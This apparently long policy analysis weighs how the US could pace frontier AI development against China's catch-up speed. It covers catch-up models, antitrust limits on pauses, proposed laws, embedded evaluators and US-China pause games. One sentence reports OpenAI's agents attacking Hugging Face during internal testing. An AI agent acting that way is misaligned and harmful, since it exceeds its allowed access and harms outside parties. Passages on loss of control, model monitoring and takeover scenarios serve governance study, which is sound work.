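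ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the United States' true lead over China and might widen it. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones by release date and nine months behind in reality, and that American companies then delay every release by another six months. If Chinese developers kept their speed, the public gap would soon shrink to one month, while the true gap stayed at nine. If losing access to new American models eventually set Chinese developers back by the full six months, the public gap would return to seven months and the true gap would grow to 15.

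The estimate's weakest assumption is that six months without new models would set Chinese developers back about six months. They could distill the older models more thoroughly or put more effort into their own methods. American companies would also earn less from each model and might buy fewer chips.

Release delays could also cause political trouble, because officials who saw Chinese models only one month behind on public tests might demand an end to the delays, even if the true lead had grown. Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

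Longer delays before release protect the American lead because companies keep developing their models in the meantime, but for the same reason these delays do less for safety than a real slowdown would. A delay gives a company time to find faults before customers or criminals get the model. It does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

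### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower, each with a single AI frontier rather than competing companies. The follower's speed has two parts:

$$\dot F_B=\underbrace{a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}}_{\text{own research}}+\underbrace{\delta\,\max(F-F_B,\,0)}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower's own research starts at speed a_B, grows with its computing power at rate γ_B, and speeds up further as its AI gets better at research, which φ measures. **Diffusion** is everything the follower learns from the leader, and each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap in capability.

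When the leader stops, diffusion at first closes the gap quickly, because the follower has a lot to learn. As the gap shrinks there is less to learn, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If its own research runs at a steady speed a, and G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$T^*=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \quad\text{where } u=\frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

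Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its catch-up time exceeds its lag by a factor of

$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

If a follower learns nothing from the leader, the factor is 1, so the simple arithmetic is right and a seven-month lag takes seven months to close. If half the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the factor is 1.4 and the same lag takes almost ten months to close. At 80 percent, the factor is 2 and closing the lag takes 14 months.

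In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. He then calculated how much diffusion those figures imply. In the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months, but only 58 percent if it is eight.

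The main case can be partly checked against estimates of compute. In that case, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Speed in this model rises with the square root of compute, so this corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. IFP's 16-fold ratio gives China about 6 percent of American compute, so its own research would run at a quarter of American speed. In the nearest case that Gan calculates, own research is at 27 percent and diffusion at 61 percent of initial progress, and the follower catches up in about nine months.

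China would catch up faster if it had as many chips as the United States. A follower with half the leader's compute could stay six months behind without learning anything from the leader, and would catch up in six months if the leader stopped. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had when doing the same work. How much the United States can slow down therefore depends on keeping China short of chips as well as on the current US lead in models.

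### Slowing down without stopping

In Gan's model, a leader that slows down keeps its lead indefinitely if it still moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. As the gap narrows, the follower learns less from the leader, until the two move at the same speed with some distance still between them. If the leader moves more slowly than the follower could alone, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

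In the main case, the leader must put at least 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research to keep its lead, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the follower's own research ran at a quarter of the leader's full speed, as IFP's ratio suggests, the minimum would rise to about 3 percent. In either case the leader could slow down drastically, but not to the 0.06 percent that American companies would choose under a common rule if they had no foreign rivals. At that pace, China would overtake them in less than 14 months.

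A leader near the minimum would keep its lead, but so narrowly that it would have no time to respond if the follower made one unexpected advance. Gan also takes the follower's behavior as given. China might spend heavily on its own research if it saw a chance to overtake, or it might slow down because it shared the fear of an accident. The AI Futures Project hopes China would slow down, but would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

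### Rules that protect America but endanger the world

A US slowdown also affects how dangerous the foreign project is when the race ends. Gan compares several rules for the takeoff period, when AI comes to surpass human scientists. In this comparison, China races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the United States does at full speed.

| Rule for American companies | Chance of global catastrophe | Part that comes from China's project | Chance of global catastrophe if both countries finish |
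|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Stop for 12 months but continue safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Give 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Give 25% of compute to safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Keep danger below a monthly ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

If China is left out, the last two rules lower the danger from American companies from 75 percent to 68 percent with the rule on older models and to 65 percent with the ceiling. If China is racing, both rules raise the global danger above what it would be with no slowdown.

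The reason is that both rules slow American companies mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. While the American companies wait, China's less careful project reaches the same dangerous level, so two such projects are running at once. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls in the most dangerous months.

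This conflicts with advice from the AI Futures Project, which would rather slow down late, when mistakes would do the most harm and AI can help with safety research. Its proposal is more flexible than the ceiling Gan tests, since it would relax the limit if China accelerated. Gan's results also don't always favor slowing down early. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time to begin a single American pause is almost 15 months after the takeoff starts.

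The finding also depends on how the race ends. The first column of percentages assumes that all danger stops when one country finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe anywhere else. Under that assumption, any delay by the leader prolongs the danger from China's project. If China's project continues to the end regardless, the last column applies, and neither rule makes things worse than racing. But a 12-month American pause then hardly helps, because most of the danger from China remains.

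All these percentages depend on Gan's assumption that American companies at full speed pose a 75 percent danger, so they are useful for comparing rules but not as forecasts.

### Making the lead longer first

The United States could gain more time to slow down by making it harder for China to catch up. In Gan's simplified formula, a 10 percent cut in the follower's own research and a 10 percent cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time. Larger cuts in his full model have these effects:

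| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

The American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 affects China's own research. It requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models.

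The six months in that title refer to a lead in compute. If Chinese developers lost the whole third, their models would arrive only about two months later under IFP's rule. In Gan's model, their own research would slow by about 18 percent, adding roughly a month to the catch-up time. The loss would hurt Chinese companies more than these averages suggest, since Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power.

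Enforcement of the US chip controls is uncertain, and Chinese companies have ways to reduce their effect. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Smaller developers are more vulnerable to the controls because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

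### If a few months turn out to be decisive

Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead important to keep. In Gan's model, a six-month lag at the start of the takeoff period equals only about 6 percent of the total distance, but a leader at full speed covers about 70 percent of it in the last six months. If the leader could use its advantage to overpower other countries, as Aschenbrenner fears, even a pause that kept America slightly ahead would give up a much larger advantage.

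But the final months are also the most dangerous. Gan places three-quarters of the danger of a full-speed race in the last three months. A country that refuses to slow down therefore gains the most capability when it is most likely to lose control of that capability.

Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Public scores don't yet show this speedup, as the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at close to its usual rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The speedup might appear first in unreleased models, so we can't tell from these scores whether a lead of months is about to become more valuable.

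If AI self-improvement is slow, the lead will last only as long as China is short of chips. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China could make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The project's forecast puts the decisive period in 2027 to 2028, but it accepts that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s. A one-year slowdown starting in 2027 would end before China had those chips, but a five-year slowdown might not.

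### Theft and independent Chinese progress

Theft of a model's parameters could end the lead at once, but Gan's equation treats diffusion as gradual learning. A pause would give spies more time to steal the best American model, and American companies would have no newer one to replace it.

Racing doesn't protect the American lead from theft, because China could steal the newer model too. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so racing could give China superhuman AI right after the United States builds it. If the companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might end up with a longer lead at the level of AI capability where it matters most. That depends on whether they can improve security faster than Chinese spies improve their methods. A slowdown that only slowed research would leave the lead more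 exposed.

China might also advance faster on its own than these estimates assume. Moonshot denies that distillation made Kimi K3 so capable and credits changes to the model's architecture. While its larger model was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and it says the new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. *America First* points out that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that American companies now use, but still predicts that slower American progress would slow open models elsewhere.

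These examples don't show that Chinese developers could progress as fast without American models. Moonshot and Z.ai have reason to play down copying, and even original methods work better with more chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, more of China's progress will come from its own research, and its catch-up time will move closer to its lag.

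### How large a lead would be enough

The people Qian spoke to in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, but they still wanted America to widen its lead first so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. Their policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei also writes that democracies should keep theirs "as large as possible". Without a stated threshold, people can keep postponing a slowdown forever on the grounds that the lead should be larger first.

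Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 is one of the few figures anyone has offered. But Anthropic doesn't present 12 months as the minimum lead at which it would support a slowdown. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks which capabilities the lead should be in, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. A government worried about cyberattacks might need a lead only in hacking ability, while one worried about economic power might care more about factories.

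A threshold would have to add the length of the slowdown to the time the country wants in reserve at the end. Suppose the United States wants to stop for a year and still have three months before China could catch up. Catching up must then take China 15 months from the start of the slowdown. If catching up takes China twice as long as its lag, a lag of seven and a half months is enough, and China may already be that far behind. If China can keep its full speed without American help, the lag must be 15 months, about twice the present one.

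Experts disagree about how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The present lead might allow one extra year but not two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than America's lead allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

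## Rules that bind every American company

In early December 2026, no American law limited how fast a company could develop AI. The leading companies had promised controls and audits but not a common speed, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on one. A statute could set a speed without that risk, but the leading bill in the House concerns disclosure and audits. Merging the companies into one national project would end their race, but it would also concentrate power and might provoke China.

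### What a company can promise alone

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its three underlying claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds evidence for the first claim and considers the other two plausible but hard to measure. The letter was not binding, and its signers asked only for the means to slow down, so people who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign.

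Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, companies admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreement on limits with authoritarian governments. A company can take only the first step alone. Anthropic committed to it at once, and OpenAI matched the commitment the same day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

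These **embedded evaluators** have ongoing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They matter for pacing because outsiders can't see how fast a company is working. As Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express, a data center training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An evaluator who can read the schedule of training runs could tell the difference.

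Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they write. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The blogger thezvi adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

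Anthropic's legislative proposals from June would answer part of this criticism. The Decoder reports that they would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and a system to rate and assign evaluators so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. Evaluators assigned by a regulator would be less likely to lose work for displeasing a company.

In November Anthropic also began to slow its own AI development. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. It postponed training its next model and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

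Anthropic's competitors are free to ignore all this. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

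Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and the public could not compare the results.

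None of the four layers limits speed. A company could double its pace and still comply, as long as its auditor found the controls working. The accord might slow a careless company a little, since repairing faults takes time. It may have a larger effect later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

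### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the **rule of reason**, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to produce less, as illegal **per se**, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to produce less, because competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

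The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which has several versions. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet defined safety conditions.

| Version | What each company does | Antitrust risk |
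|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Signs its own contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Promises its competitors that it will pause | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |

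The measures that would make a pause last would also be the best evidence against the companies in an antitrust suit. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down what would trigger a pause, inspected each other's training and punished whoever broke the deal, they would create a record of the agreement that a plaintiff has to prove.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, reasoning that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

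Companies can cooperate on safety research with much less legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow capabilities with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A federal law on cooperative research gives the second kind some protection. A company can host embedded evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. By the same reasoning, a shared test for hacking ability should be easier to defend than a shared release date for models that pass it.

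Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (as SpaceXAI), alleging that they agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and doesn't claim the companies' safety fears are fake. Amodei had written that certain conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs cite these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

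Lehane says the companies need no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He could be right about shared standards even if an agreement on speed would be illegal. The plaintiffs must also show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that their leaders share an opinion. Google's four releases in about five weeks suggest that it made no such agreement. In late October the parties were still arguing over whether xAI could separate itself from the case, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*.

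### What a waiver would need

An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But their guidance wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Companies would need an exemption from Congress to agree on how fast to develop AI without antitrust risk.

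Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. It would probably have to list what companies may discuss, exclude prices and customers, and require an official to attend. Congress may reject even a narrow exemption. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse".

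A waiver would also leave any company free to refuse. Amodei himself thinks regulating all American frontier companies would be more effective because it would cover the unwilling ones. Such a law would also largely solve the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its competitors.

### Amodei's outline for a law

On November 30 Amodei published five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. He wants them to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply. The table is based on Diario TI's summary.

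| Principle | What companies would have to do | Who would check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Independent auditors |
| Testing | Submit models to tests in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Government agencies or licensed testers; regulators could block training, internal use or release |
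| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access much like an employee's | The evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work | A qualified agency, which could extend the wait |
| Pacing | Not train or deploy a model beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | A qualified agency, which would set the thresholds |

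The fourth principle limits how often AI can improve itself. If each model must wait 60 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most about six generations a year, however quickly each model works. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait allows 26. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, so a few very large jumps could still outpace safety research.

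The fifth principle would deal with large jumps, but Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds, which he prefers to limits on compute. Inspectors can check a compute limit more easily, by counting chips and hours, but it doesn't account for better methods that get more out of the same chips. Capability thresholds cover such methods but depend on tests that companies could try to game.

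The exemption for safety work could become the biggest loophole. Researchers who use a model to make its successor follow instructions more reliably are doing safety work, but customers also pay more for a reliable model. An embedded evaluator would often have to judge whether a project's purpose was safety or commercial gain.

Thezvi supports the principles but doubts that audits will have enough force. He fears that a determined company could game a risk report, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down. The power to block a dangerous model would also let an administration punish a company it disliked, so the law would need published standards and a right of appeal.

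### Acting at a threshold, or proving safety first

IFP would restrict companies later than Amodei would. It proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities to serving customers or to making further automation safer. IFP's immediate recommendations are preparatory, including a transparency law and at least $84 million a year for the government's testing center, CAISI.

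This approach has little downside if AI turns out to be bad at research. Anthropic's benchmarking, which IFP cites, suggests that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's index doesn't show a speedup. Even under IFP's version of pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today, so the rules could arrive too late. IFP wants rigorous analysis before anyone sets a threshold, but it also asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress is exponential.

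The AI Futures Project's regime relies on **safety cases**, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI company would have to show that training or using its next model keeps the risk below a limit, and a regulator would decide whether the argument was good enough.

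Safety cases and capability thresholds differ most when test results are unclear, as Anthropic's often are. A threshold rule would then let a company continue until someone proved that its model was dangerous, while a much stricter safety-case rule would make it stop until it could show that the model was safe. The safety-case rule would therefore tend to slow companies most as their models became most capable. In Gan's model, slowing down that late could raise the global danger if China kept racing.

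A regulator would also need enough experts to find flaws in an argument written by the people who built the model. If it had too few, it might approve weak cases or delay sound ones. Gan's estimate that a common rule could remove most of the danger from the company race assumes that the rule sets the right speed and every company obeys it.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says its proposals go further by adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The state laws make it easier to see what companies are doing but don't limit how fast they develop AI. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect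 whistleblowers.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Fiefia criticizes a provision that would override state laws for three years, calling that "a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

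In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in force. States could keep experimenting with stricter audits, though courts might have to decide which laws count as more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, which would bind every company and end the race at some level of capability. Casar says the ban should cover systems "too powerful for humans to control". But that description is hard to turn into a legal test, because a regulator would have to recognize such a system before anyone finished building it.

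The Congress that takes office in January 2027 may be more willing to act. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats still have too few seats to pass a speed limit alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

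### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics think Anthropic wants regulation to keep out competitors. The American Conservative argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to drug companies that design the approval process for generic drugs and make it so expensive that none reach the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning.

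Rivals seem to share the suspicion. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI each called the president in August to oppose a proposed industry self-regulatory body because they said it would entrench the top three labs. But he adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company doesn't usually capture a government that is punishing it. The rivals may also have opposed the body because they wanted to develop AI faster.

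In August, Amodei answered similar accusations by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Whether a rule slows them depends on what it limits. Audits have a large fixed cost. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which a small developer couldn't pay, so a law that required such audits of every developer would protect the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is meant to spare small developers by covering only companies that train very large models.

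A speed limit at the frontier has the opposite effect at first, because it lets exempt companies catch up. If the leaders had to work at half speed, an exempt company six months behind would catch up in a year. It would then face the same limit, so it couldn't pull ahead. The leaders would lose their lead in models but might keep their customers and their chips. A power to block unsafe models could fall hardest on open-weight developers, because they can't withdraw a published model or monitor how people use it. This could happen even if nobody intended the power to protect closed models.

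A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public, as the companies in Gan's model do. Karpf's complaint that the industry would be policing itself is a reason for public officials to write and enforce the rule, rather than to have no rule.

### Merging the companies into one project

A government could end the race between American companies by merging all their frontier work into one project. Researchers who now compete would answer to a single director, and nobody could gain by cutting a test short to launch before a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence.

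The project would also have more chips than any one company. By IFP's rule for converting compute into months, pooling the compute of three equal companies would put the project ahead of where any one of them would be by

$$3.25 \times \log_2 3 \approx 5.2 \text{ months}$$

It could spend those months on safety. But a merger doesn't limit speed by itself, and a government that created the project to beat China might appoint a director who wants to use the extra chips to go faster.

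Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, considered such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found its effect on racing unclear and opposed it mainly because it would concentrate power. As long as several companies have comparable models, no official or executive can easily use one against the rest of the country, since others can expose the attempt or defend against it. A single project would remove that check. IFP similarly worries that automated research could leave one private company with far better models than the public has.

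Supporters can reply that a private monopoly would be worse, because voters can't remove a chief executive. If AI systems that improve themselves let one company pull far ahead, keeping the companies separate won't keep them balanced. Congress could also divide control of the project and require outside inspection. But those safeguards would have to work inside a secret program, where officials could cite national security to keep critics out.

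The other objection is that such a project could provoke China. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence would give America decisive military superiority, as the project's rationale assumes, China has reason to sabotage the project or even go to war before America finishes it, which would defeat the project's purpose. The Chinese government has shown no sign of gathering its companies' compute into a state project, but an American one could persuade it to start. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra enmity can cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors, so turning a five-company race into an all-out contest between two states might not make anyone safer.

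A single project might still be easier to include in an agreement with China, because inspectors would have only one organization to watch and the government could order it to slow down. But a law that limits every company's speed would also let the government promise a slower pace, while keeping the independent companies that could expose an abuse of power.

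## What an agreement between the United States and China would need

The United States and China would both rather pause than race if each one's fear of losing control of AI were strong enough relative to its fear of losing to the other, and if each expected to catch the other cheating in time. Inspectors could count chips and watch large training runs, but they would struggle to tell how fast AI was improving itself. By autumn 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

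### When both states would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their preprint has four parameters:

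- the capability gap, Δ, which is zero if the states are level;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, which both states suffer, measured in units where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty, σ, which makes it likelier that the state behind wins anyway.

The winning state's AI causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if that state raced and is safe if it paused. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

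Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then wins 82 percent of the time. If C is 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57 to that state, while pausing too would give it an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for higher values of C.

| What the state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
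| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When the cost C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. When C is 4, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, which they call Trust. When C is 10, each pauses even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony. Preemption gives way to Trust when C is about 1.6, and Trust to Safe Harmony when C is about 8.9.

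The fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.6. So an American government that fears losing control of AI may want a pause when a Chinese government with the same fear does not.

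A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7 in the level race, the two changes occur at costs of 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier still. If the uncertainty, σ, doubles to 0.2, the changes occur at 0.8 and 2.2.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures luck, because one of the states always wins, though they describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. A state that pauses can still win, so their pause isn't a permanent ban. They think governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite polls, open letters, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked. Most of their evidence comes from America and its allies, so it doesn't show much about how Xi Jinping would estimate C.

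### What rivals should know about each other

Inspections would show each government how far the other had got, and that knowledge could make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with one winner. In the new model, the "decisiveness" of the race determines how much a small advantage raises a state's chance of winning.

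If a state learns that the gap between it and its rival is large, it has little reason to take risks, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins. But if it learns that the rival is close, it may abandon its precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities makes most races safer overall, but makes a race more dangerous when a small cut in safety would greatly improve a state's chance of winning. In their main example, openness starts to increase the danger at the point where cutting safety by a tenth of its full range would raise a state's chance of winning an even race from 50 to 65 percent.

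The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up, but the Americans couldn't see how many missiles he had and hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The space race shows the opposite danger. The launch of Sputnik proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite program. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases are more useful for explaining the model than for testing it.

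Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be easier when neither state knows who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this is true only if the race is very decisive. Officials who believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive therefore have some reason to fear inspections that reveal a close rival. If such a lead matters less, inspections should make the race less intense even before they enforce any limit.

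### Deterring a secret breach

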